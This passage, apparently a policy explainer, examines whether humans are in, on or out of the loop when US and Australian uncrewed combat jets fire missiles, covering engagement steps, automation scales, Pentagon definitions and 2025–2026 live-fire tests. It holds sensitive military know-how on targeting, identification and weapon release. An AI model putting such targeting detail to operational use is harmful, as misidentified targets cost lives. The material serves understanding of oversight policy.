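# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of collaborative combat aircraft

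## What collaborative combat aircraft are and how an engagement unfolds

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that carries out tasks a human gives it, usually alongside crewed fighters. The human might order it to patrol a stretch of sea or search a sector, and its onboard software turns the order into headings, speeds and sensor settings. The US Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous, and journalists often call them loyal wingmen. They extend the reach of the fighters' sensors and weapons, and can also act as decoys or collect intelligence. They take on risks that pilots would otherwise face, as Military Times explained in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

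Because a CCA can carry missiles, an air force must decide how much of an attack the aircraft's software may carry out alone. Two arrangements dominate the debate. With a human in the loop, the software waits for a person's approval before it takes a given step. With a human on the loop, it takes the step unless a person who is watching stops it. An air force can use different arrangements for different steps of the same attack.

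The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, has a crew on the ground, with a pilot who flies it over a satellite link and a sensor operator who points its cameras. An autopilot can hold a course, but a pilot is always assigned to that one aircraft. The operator of a CCA, the person who controls it at a given moment, does not steer it. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a test in which a ground crew enabled a prototype's autonomy mode from a console, and an operator sent it mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* calls such orders "intent-based commands." Because the operator specifies the result and the aircraft flies itself, one person can, at least in principle, direct several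 aircraft.

The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, can also steer itself after launch without human help. It makes one flight toward one target and, unlike a CCA, cannot be reused. For control, this difference probably matters less than when the self-steering begins. A missile starts steering itself only after someone has chosen a target and fired, whereas a CCA starts earlier, when nobody may yet know whether there is a target.

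### The US program at the end of 2026

The Air Force has ordered two designs into production for Increment 1, the first phase of its program: General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. It announced the contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, and dropped the "Y" that marks a prototype from both names, though the test aircraft are still called YFQ-42 and YFQ-44. The service declined to disclose the contracts' value or how many of each aircraft it is buying. Airforce Technology reported in December that General Atomics was building FQ-42s with its own money while the government's funding plans advanced.

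Both designs went from contract to first flight in under 18 months, which is quick for a combat aircraft, according to a speaker in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*. He credited much of that speed to earlier work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The FQ-42 prototype began flight tests in August 2025 and the FQ-44 prototype in October. Each has since fired a missile in a test. Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) that CCAs flew together in formation for the first time in November 2026 and executed tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

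The U.S. Air Force has raised its fleet goals. At the time of the contracts, it spoke of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The newer goal is at least 500 by 2032, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). If the Air Force only just met the first target, it would have to add about 350 aircraft in two or three years to meet the second. Congress also has to fund them. The fiscal 2027 request was the first to seek money for buying CCAs as well as developing them, and Stassis put its total at $2.37 billion, including $996.5 million for procurement.

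Pilots of the F-22 stealth fighter are expected to be the first to control CCAs from the air. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, expects pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 to do so too, and one F-22 pilot has already controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. Operational service should begin around the end of the decade.

Until then, most of the evidence comes from tests and exercises. In July 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized Air Force unit that prepares CCAs for service, practiced refueling FQ-44 prototypes, arming them with inert missiles and relaunching them, according to Military Embedded Systems in *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In early December, two prototypes of each design flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for a harder trial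 at the upcoming Emerald Flag, an exercise that usually focuses on networks and command links. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of a CCA "end-to-end chain", and the first time CCAs joined older and newer crewed fighters in one offensive operation against enemy air power. He expected it to be small. The Air Force's work still appears to be at an early stage, since one thing he wanted to learn was whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly.

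### Two layers of software

A CCA runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air, and mission autonomy turns a task such as "patrol this area" into maneuvers and sensor use. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, described flight autonomy as safety-critical and tightly coupled to the aircraft, as Autonomy Global reported in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. For example, the mission software might plan a racetrack-shaped patrol and call for an eastward turn at a certain altitude. The flight software would then move the control surfaces and throttle to make that turn.

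In the scheme the U.S. Air Force set out in *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the maker of the airframe provides the flight autonomy and a separate company writes the mission autonomy. Six companies are in a six-year pool for the mission software, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force has already ordered the aircraft and plans to name a primary provider of the mission software by summer 2027.

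The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a technical standard that the government owns, makes this possible. According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, it standardizes interfaces and reference code so that one company's mission program can exchange data with another company's aircraft. The consortium behind the standard also supplies a development kit. The airframe maker still has to integrate both layers into a working aircraft.

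The separation lets a buyer replace the software without replacing the jet, so the buyer does not depend on a single company. It also addresses safety, because any change to the code that keeps an aircraft flying can reopen the question of whether the aircraft is airworthy, which takes time to settle. When the service published the standard in July 2026, it argued in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) that keeping mission systems separate from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates without affecting airworthiness.

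Early results suggest that software for collaborative combat aircraft can be replaced easily, but they do not show how well it would perform in a fight. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) quotes Col. John Dayton, an Air Force architecture official, as saying that replacing a human-machine interface once took four months and now takes under five hours, though he was describing proof "in the lab". In flight, an FQ-44 prototype began a sortie under Shield AI's Hivemind software and switched to Anduril's Lattice before landing, according to *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, Open Arsenal's public hub for the standard.

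Under this arrangement, an airworthiness finding covers whether an aircraft flies safely, but does not cover whether its mission software can distinguish a fighter from an airliner. A software update could change how a CCA searches, what it reports, or which target it ranks first without affecting its airworthiness. Two outwardly identical FQ-44s might therefore behave differently in the air, and so might the same FQ-44 a month later. This matters for human control because operators who have learned what to expect from one version have to learn again when the software changes.

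### One engagement beyond visual range

An engagement has seven steps: detect, identify, select, authorize, release, guide, and assess the result of the shot. The plan for Emerald Flag in La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) divides the engagement into five parts, with much the same content.

Suppose two F-22s and four CCAs are flying toward a defended coast, and unknown aircraft are approaching from 100 kilometers away, too far away for anyone to see. If both groups fly at 300 meters per second, they close at 600 meters per second and meet in under three minutes. These numbers are illustrative, but the time available in a real engagement is roughly similar.

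Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast it is closing, but it emits a signal that the other side can detect. Infrared sensors and radio receivers don't emit a signal, but a single one gives a direction and only a poor estimate of distance. Two aircraft some way apart can compare directions and locate the object where the lines cross. This is one reason to spread sensors across a team, and a CCA flying ahead can also use its radar while the F-22s behind it keep theirs off. The aircraft use sensor data to form a track, which is an estimate of where an object is and where it is going. They share tracks over datalinks, and a command aircraft or a ground radar may contribute others.

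Once the team has a track, it must work out whether the aircraft is an enemy. A fighter can send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since it may be neutral, or friendly with a faulty transponder. Crews therefore also check whether the aircraft took off from an enemy airfield or is following an airline route, what type of radar it is using, and whether its radar echo shows the pattern that a particular engine's fan blades produce. Some of this information comes from the team's own sensors and some from intelligence files that planners load before takeoff. Crews can misidentify aircraft even at close range. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Electronic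 queries had failed to identify the helicopters as friendly, and the pilots then misidentified them by eye.

The evidence needed before firing depends partly on the rules of engagement, which are orders from higher command on when, where and against whom a unit may use force. In a tense peace, the rules may limit pilots to firing on aircraft that attack or show clear intent to attack. In open war, commanders may declare an entire air force hostile, and the rules then allow attacks on any aircraft firmly identified as belonging to it. The rules may also require two independent kinds of evidence for a shot at something nobody can see, or put an area off limits altogether. Crews learn the rules before the mission, and headquarters can change them during it. The rules are general and do not amount to a decision to attack any particular aircraft.

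Selection pairs a target with a shooter. It uses the list of identified tracks and the position, fuel, and remaining missiles reported by each friendly aircraft. It also uses missile range, which onboard computers calculate continuously. A missile can reach much farther against a target approaching at high altitude than against one fleeing at low altitude. In the Emerald Flag plan, the pilot or authorized operator can assign the attack to a crewed fighter or a CCA, whichever is better suited, and a CCA that does not shoot may still supply targeting data for one that does.

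Authorization is a human's permission to use a weapon, within limits on target, place, time and number of shots. The person giving it needs to know what the identification is based on, whether the rules of engagement allow the shot, where friendly and civilian aircraft are, and whether someone else is already firing at the same track. Very little of this information reaches that person directly. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer whom Trevithick quotes, described a process that gathers data from every available sensor, tries to make sense of it, and passes the result to the individual responsible for lethal decisions. That individual judges information that software has already sorted, and an error in detection or identification can look like a fact.

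Release is the launch of the missile. The CCA needs a valid command received over a datalink, a current track to load into the missile, and confirmation from its own systems that the weapon is working and can leave the aircraft safely. The FQ-42 carries the missile in an internal bay, so the bay doors must also open. According to Airforce Technology, test flights with inert missiles before the first shots checked the connection to the weapon and whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

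After launch, an AIM-120 uses its own motion sensors to fly toward the target's predicted position. An aircraft that is still tracking the target can send the missile corrections along the way. Near the end, the missile turns on its own small radar and homes in. Fired from 60 kilometers at an approaching target and averaging perhaps 1,000 meters per second, it would take about 45 seconds to arrive. Cutting off the corrections makes a miss more likely but does not reliably stop the missile, and its radar may find something other than what the person who authorized the shot intended to hit.

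During assessment, the team judges whether the target is still a threat. At this distance the evidence is indirect, such as a track that vanishes or breaks into pieces, a flash on an infrared sensor, or a sudden loss of height. A pilot diving hard to escape can produce some of the same signs. If the team wrongly concludes that the target was destroyed, it leaves an armed enemy in the fight. If it wrongly concludes that the missile missed, it returns to target selection and may fire another of the small jet's few missiles at wreckage.

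## What in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean

Suppose the software on one of the four CCAs approaching the coast pairs one of the CCA's missiles with a hostile aircraft and shows the pairing to the F-22 pilot who controls the CCA. The pilot is turning hard to avoid an incoming missile and does not answer. If the pilot is in the loop, the CCA holds its fire. If the pilot is on the loop, the CCA fires when the time to object runs out. If the pilot is out of the loop, the CCA fires whatever the pilot does, because no human can approve or stop the shot in time.

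The three modes therefore differ in what happens if the human does nothing once the machine is ready to take a step. In the loop, the machine does not act unless the human consents. On the loop, it acts unless the human vetoes the step. Out of the loop, neither the human's silence nor an order changes what it does. The test starts when the machine is ready because a human has always acted earlier, if only by ordering the aircraft into the air.

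Consent and a veto lead to the same shots if the pilot would judge each proposal the same way under both and always answers in time. If the pilot answers only 90 proposals out of 100, the results can differ only in the other ten. Pilots may fail to answer because they are busy, missed the message or are dead, or because jamming has cut the link, and the CCA may have no way to tell which. When no answer comes, the CCA holds fire under consent, so a real enemy may escape or fire first, but under a veto it shoots, even if the software has picked the wrong aircraft.

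### A different answer for each step

A CCA on patrol turns at the end of its racetrack pattern without human approval, but the same aircraft may need a human's consent before it fires. Describing the whole aircraft as "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which step the term refers to.

The table below applies the question to a CCA as the US Air Force describes it. The entries are inferences from officials' public remarks and from the plan for Emerald Flag, in which a pilot or authorized operator assigns each attack. New mission software could probably change several entries.

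| Step | What happens if the human does nothing | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the assigned task | The CCA keeps flying it and adjusts course and height as needed | On the loop |
| Detect | The CCA keeps searching and sharing tracks | On the loop |
| Identify | Software attaches a likely identity to the track, but nobody has yet accepted it as grounds for a shot | On the loop for the label, in the loop for acting on it |
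| Select | Software may rank targets and suggest a shooter, but it commits no missile | In the loop |
| Authorize | The CCA waits | In the loop |
| Release | The missile stays aboard | In the loop |
| Guide | The missile homes in on its own | Out of the loop, at least near the end |
| Assess | Software reports whether the track has vanished, but the CCA does not fire again | On the loop for the report, in the loop for another shot |

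The on-the-loop entries depend on an operator watching the software. The operator can redirect a search or correct a wrong identity only after noticing a problem, and could miss it if the software is updating dozens of tracks.

Modes can also change during a mission. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines an F-35A leading several MQ-28 Ghost Bats, Boeing's uncrewed jets for the Australian air force, against enemy air defenses. When a new radar appears, the Ghost Bats recommend changing the formation and what their sensors search for. The mission commander weighs the recommendation, sets limits, and authorizes the Ghost Bats to make small maneuvers on their own, but keeps authority over lethal force. The recommended change needs the commander's consent. That one consent puts a series of later maneuvers on the loop, because they go ahead within the set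 limits unless the commander intervenes.

In another of Visser's scenarios, two F-35A pilots lose contact with headquarters on the way to a fortified target. They check fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, and decide to continue. They then release JASSM-ERs, long-range cruise missiles that refine their own approach and aim point, and turn for home without further contact. The pilots are in the loop for the decision to attack and out of it for the missiles' last adjustments. Visser uses these hypothetical scenarios to argue that a human should remain the ultimate decision-maker, but they also show how quickly one strike can pass through different modes.

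### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, long before anyone built a CCA, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of how people and computers can share control, in a report on undersea vehicles. Sound carries signals through water slowly, so an operator on the surface who steers a vehicle remotely sees the result late. Giving the vehicle's computer a whole task can work better, but somebody then has to decide how much the computer may do before it checks with the operator.

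Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000. The table paraphrases their version and adds the mode that follows from the silence question.

| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the human decides and acts alone | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
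| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Out of the loop |

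The scale changes from consent to veto between levels 5 and 6. Half of its levels are on the consent side, so "in the loop" covers both a pilot who finds, judges and attacks a target unaided and one who presses a button when a box on the screen turns red. The second pilot does much less of the thinking, but in both cases the attack requires a human act.

Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the human learns after the system acts. If a CCA fired at four aircraft in turn and reported each launch, the pilot would be out of the loop for the first shot, because the report would come too late to stop it, but might still have time to stop the other three. Someone might call this attack "on the loop" or "out of the loop" depending only on whether they mean the series or the first missile.

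Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single level of automation is not enough to describe a system. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A CCA could gather tracks with almost no human involvement but still need human approval (level 5) before taking a shot. The seven steps of an engagement divide the work more finely on the same principle.

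### How the labels entered the weapons debate

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. The Air Force was already using the phrases in 2009, when it predicted in its long-term plan for uncrewed aircraft that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out decisions.

*Losing Humanity*, a report published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought all three labels into the public argument about weapons. It divided robotic weapons into those that select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under the oversight of a human who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (out of the loop). This division is close to the silence question, but it sorts whole weapons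 rather than steps. The report also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

Governments have not agreed to use these terms or any others. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

### The Pentagon's three classes

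The US Defense Department issued its own scheme in the same month as *Losing Humanity*, in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not use the loop labels. The most important question under it is who selects the target, where selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of the directive, defines the classes as follows:

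- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system that gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

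Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The directive's main distinction is therefore between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the autonomous category includes both weapons that a human can veto and weapons that nobody can stop.

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote "human-supervised" where it now writes "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision also dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. These changes probably have no practical effect, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

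In simple cases the two schemes agree. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Noah Tan roughly matches "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised class. A CCA that fires only at a target aircraft its pilot has picked, and only on the pilot's order, is in the loop and semi-autonomous. A CCA that picks the target itself and fires unless the pilot objects within 20 seconds is on the loop and operator-supervised.

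The loop terms and the Department of Defense's categories treat the timing of a shot differently. The department's directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Suppose a pilot selects one enemy bomber and leaves the CCA to choose the best moment to fire, which it can then do without further input. The pilot is in the loop when selecting the target but on the loop at release, or out of it if there is no time or means to cancel. The directive classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous throughout.

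They also differ in how they treat the first shot. Under the directive, a supervising operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but not necessarily before the weapon fires. A ship's defensive gun might open fire on an incoming missile before any sailor could react, and a sailor might then stop the gun before it hit a friendly helicopter behind the missile. The gun could qualify as operator-supervised even though its first burst was out of the loop.

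The directive also covers everything a weapon system is meant to be able to do, while the silence question applies only to what a machine is doing now. If a CCA had one setting that required consent and another that let it pick its own targets, a pilot using the consent setting would be in the loop. The Defense Department would still treat the aircraft as an autonomous weapon system when deciding whether senior officials must review it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a CCA that carries only sensors would seem to fall outside it, even if its software identifies the aircraft that an F-22 then shoots down. Tan also worries that autonomy may increasingly lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in the weapon.

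"Semi-autonomous" is easy to misread because the Air Force also uses the word for CCAs in general. In press releases it usually means that the aircraft flies itself under human direction, while in the directive it means that an operator chooses what the weapon will hit. A CCA that a press release calls semi-autonomous could therefore be autonomous under the directive.

These definitions may change. In a memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had until early September, 90 days, but no revised text appears to have been public by early December. Three days before the memorandum, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would put nearly identical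 definitions of the three classes into law. One of its few changes replaces "individual targets" with "single targets", probably because the bill uses "individual" to mean a human being.

### Other uses of the same words

Officials and companies use the loop labels in contradictory ways, sometimes within the same service. Col. John Ohlund runs an Air Force team that develops tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft from the ground or from a command aircraft. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, he says that a human in the loop helps create the decision. With a human on the loop, he says, the computer does all the recommending, triaging, prioritizing and sequencing, and the human "will then just make some final decisions."

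Both of Ohlund's arrangements are in the loop if the test is what happens when the human doesn't respond. The human makes the final decision, so nothing happens without a response. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron ran the experiments with Ohlund's team, says in the same article that the human will always be the final decision-maker.

Ohlund is describing a real difference, though. In one of the 2025 experiments, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No battle manager can read 300 options in a fight, so the software's ranking largely determines which ones the human considers. On the ten-level scale, this is a move from level 1 or 2 to level 3, 4 or 5, where the software takes over much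 of the work but still needs the human's consent.

The military's joint targeting doctrine uses "human in the loop" in yet another sense. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision approved in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its report. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and it envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. This definition does not clearly cover a CCA that proposes a shot and waits for approval, which seems to be the arrangement the Air Force is most likely to use. The human initiates the shot by consenting to it, but if the action is the whole attack, beginning with the proposal, the software initiates it.

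*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay on command systems for the age of hypersonic weapons, defines the terms differently again. In its definitions, a human in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a human on the loop controls only its planning. "In the loop" therefore covers both a form of consent (the power to start the machine) and a veto (the power to stop it). Someone who controls only the plan, and cannot interrupt it, would be out of the loop once the machine began to carry it out. The essay later uses a clearer pair of terms, "management by consent" and "management by exception", which correspond closely to consent and veto.

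Anduril, which builds the FQ-44, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", Tan writes in Just Security. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator must make the final call on whether an Altius attacks or aborts, which would put the operator in the loop. The two statements can both be true if one is about what the drone can do and the other is about how its users operate it.

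People outside the unit that uses a drone may be unable to tell which mode it was in. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked without an operator's involvement. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and maintains that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's strikes. Wreckage would probably not settle the matter, because the same airframe could have carried out either kind of attack.

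The inconsistency could be dangerous in a cockpit. A pilot who learned the term from Ohlund's team would expect an "on the loop" CCA to wait for a final decision. If the company that wrote the software meant that the CCA fires unless someone objects, the pilot might stay silent to prevent a shot, and the aircraft would fire. The Department of Defense requires displays that show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. For a CCA, that would have to include what the aircraft will do if the pilot does not reply.

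Public assurances are hard to interpret for the same reason. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." That could mean a pilot approves each shot, or a commander starts an operation and then watches it. The official also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is more informative because it names the steps.

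### Hard cases

Suppose a CCA signals that it will fire in two seconds unless the pilot objects. Formally the pilot is on the loop, because an objection would prevent the shot. But if the message takes half a second to reach the display, the pilot takes another half second to look at it, and pressing the button and sending the reply take half a second more, the pilot has only half a second to judge whether the target is an enemy. These figures are illustrative, but no plausible ones would leave much time for thought. A pilot who first sees the track when the message appears can veto the shot by reflex but cannot assess the target. In practice that pilot is out of the loop, and Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic would have classified the case that way in 2012.

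Two seconds may be enough for a pilot who has already watched the same track for a minute. That pilot may have decided that the aircraft is probably an airliner and be ready to object if the CCA chooses it. Whether the human has a real veto depends on the length of the window, what they knew before it opened, and how many other proposals arrived at the same time.

A two-second limit reduces human control much less when the pilot must consent to each shot than when the pilot can only veto it. If the pilot doesn't approve in time, the proposal lapses and the CCA keeps its missile, so the side using consent misses some shots. The window also doesn't always have to be short. In the earlier example of F-22s and CCAs nearing a coast, two seconds would use up only 1.2 of the 100 kilometers between the two groups. But a missile five kilometers away and approaching at 1,000 meters per second would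 arrive in five seconds.

Suppose a pilot under consent approves every proposal without reading it. The pilot is still in the loop, because the shots would end if the pilot stopped pressing the button, was killed, or lost the link to jamming. That is a real protection, but nobody is checking the software's choice of targets, so any aircraft it misidentifies will be fired on, just as it would be without a pilot. How often people behave like this is a question for experiments on supervision. If the pilot taped the button down, the CCA would fire without any further action from the pilot, and it would no longer be under in-the-loop control, even if its manual still called the setting that.

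The silence question therefore shows who controls the default, but not how well that person judges. A pilot who follows ten tracks closely and vetoes two of the proposed shots may exercise more judgment than one who approves all ten without reading them. Defense Department policy separately requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "judgment" seems to mean more than pressing a button. Cowen and Williams prefer consent partly because it keeps the operator active, and they would also have operators critique the machine's plan and work through alternatives before it proceeds. They make an exception for cases where almost no time is left.

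The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, although they can look like the clearest example of a human out of the loop. Once an AIM-120 has turned on its own radar, the pilot who fired it can do little or nothing to call it back. The classification requires crews to use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected. The reasoning is that a human has already chosen the targets, and the missile has only a small volume of sky and perhaps a few seconds in which to go wrong.

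Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, shows why the selection step matters. The Harpy searches for enemy radars, chooses one that is transmitting, and dives into it. Like the AIM-120, it finishes its attack without human help, but the two differ in how the target is selected. The pilot who fires an AIM-120 has usually picked out a particular aircraft, whereas the crew that launches a Harpy may not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. Tan therefore considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A CCA sent to shoot down whatever hostile aircraft it found in an area, with no further approval, would resemble the Harpy at the selection step, even if every missile it fired was an ordinary AIM-120.

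## What a human authorizes when an uncrewed aircraft fires

The U.S. Air Force announced the first missile shot by an American CCA in a July 2026 press release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The release states as policy that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programs, as saying that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

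The policy rules out autonomous employment of weapons, while White says the tests demonstrated it. These statements are consistent if the human decides what to hit and the aircraft gets into position, loads the track into the missile, picks the moment and launches. UK Defence Journal interpreted the release this way, with a human who sets parameters and authorizes the shot, and an aircraft that carries out parts of the resulting sequence.

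Much then depends on the parameters, which the release does not describe. They could be narrow, such as "Track 7, one missile, within 30 seconds", or broad, such as "any fighter north of this line until noon". A pilot who sets the narrow parameters has picked the target and left only the mechanics to the software. The broad ones fix the type of aircraft, the area and the time, but let the software choose which aircraft to destroy. For both statements to hold in a meaningful sense, the parameters must fix the target and limit the place, time and number of shots, so that the permission does not end up applying to some other aircraft.

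### Three live-fire tests

The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 from under its wing over the Mojave Desert at a "digital" target, a simulated aircraft that existed only as data. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the fullest account of the sequence, from Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar. Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". By Shushnar's account, the operator gave a narrow authorization, one order to engage one target.

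Neither Shushnar nor the Air Force said who or where the operator was. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) places a human supervisor on the ground. That is plausible, but the article's only listed source, the Air Force release, does not mention it. New Atlas also describes the onboard computer as seeking out the target and locking on. This is harder to believe, because in Shushnar's account the software received a track, and there was no real aircraft for a sensor to find.

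Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that "it was tracking the target," but declined to give more details, citing operational security. A simulated aircraft reflects no radar waves, so he may have meant that the missile followed position data from the CCA. The public accounts also leave out where the track came from, how long the aircraft waited between order and launch, and whether the operator could have canceled.

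Reports disagree about whether the missile was live, though this doesn't affect the question of who decided to fire. Breaking Defense, Trevithick and New Atlas all call it live, while Stassis reports that an Air Force spokesperson told Military Times it was inert. They may be describing different parts of the missile. If it flew toward its target, as Wilsbach's remark implies, its rocket motor worked, so it was not inert in the way that the dummy missiles on earlier flights were. But hitting a simulated aircraft doesn't require an explosive warhead, and test missiles often carry measuring equipment instead. The missile most likely had a live motor and no live warhead, though no official appears to have said so explicitly.

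The YFQ-42A fired its AIM-120 in November 2026 over the Navy's China Lake range, also in the Mojave. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that this target was digital too. This time the missile came from an internal bay, which helps hide the aircraft from radar. Officials have disclosed less about the human's part in this shot than in the July one. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) does not mention an operator. The Air Force announcement, which Rogoway (2026) quotes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*, mentions operators only when describing the earlier flights with inert missiles.

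In July, White called the YFQ-44A's tests "operational validation" of the autonomous sequence. That seems too strong for one announced shot at a simulated target in secluded airspace. A system that worked only one time in twenty could still pass a one-shot test. Because the targets in July and November were both simulated, neither shot could show whether the team would have recognized a real enemy, or whether an operator would have noticed a mistake in time.

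Australia used a real target on December 8, 2025, when an MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 missile at the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025) is also much clearer about who had authority. Once the MQ-28 was airborne, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, took "custodianship" of it, meaning responsibility for safety and for overseeing the engagement. An F/A-18F fighter flying in formation with the MQ-28 found and tracked the target and shared the data with both other aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A, and fired.

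The E-7A operator therefore approved a shot at a target that another crew had identified. Boeing and the Australian government have not disclosed the full control scheme, the datalinks, or the sensor chain used in the last moments before launch. The scope of the permission is also unclear. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of Australia's air force, spoke of passing "command authorities" for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage and fire, which could describe a single order to shoot or something broader.

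| Test | Who gave the order | From where | Target | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | An unnamed operator | The ground, according to New Atlas alone | Simulated | Limits on the order, source of the track, whether the operator could cancel |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Not identified | Not identified | Simulated | The same, and the sequence from track to launch |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | An operator aboard an E-7A | The air | A real drone, destroyed | Full control scheme, datalinks, sensors used just before launch |

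None of these tests settles how much an operator may leave unspecified in an order. An order to hit one known target on a closed range is the easiest case. In wartime, operators would probably give broader orders, because an operator with four CCAs and twenty hostile tracks has little time to name each target.

### From one shot to anything hostile

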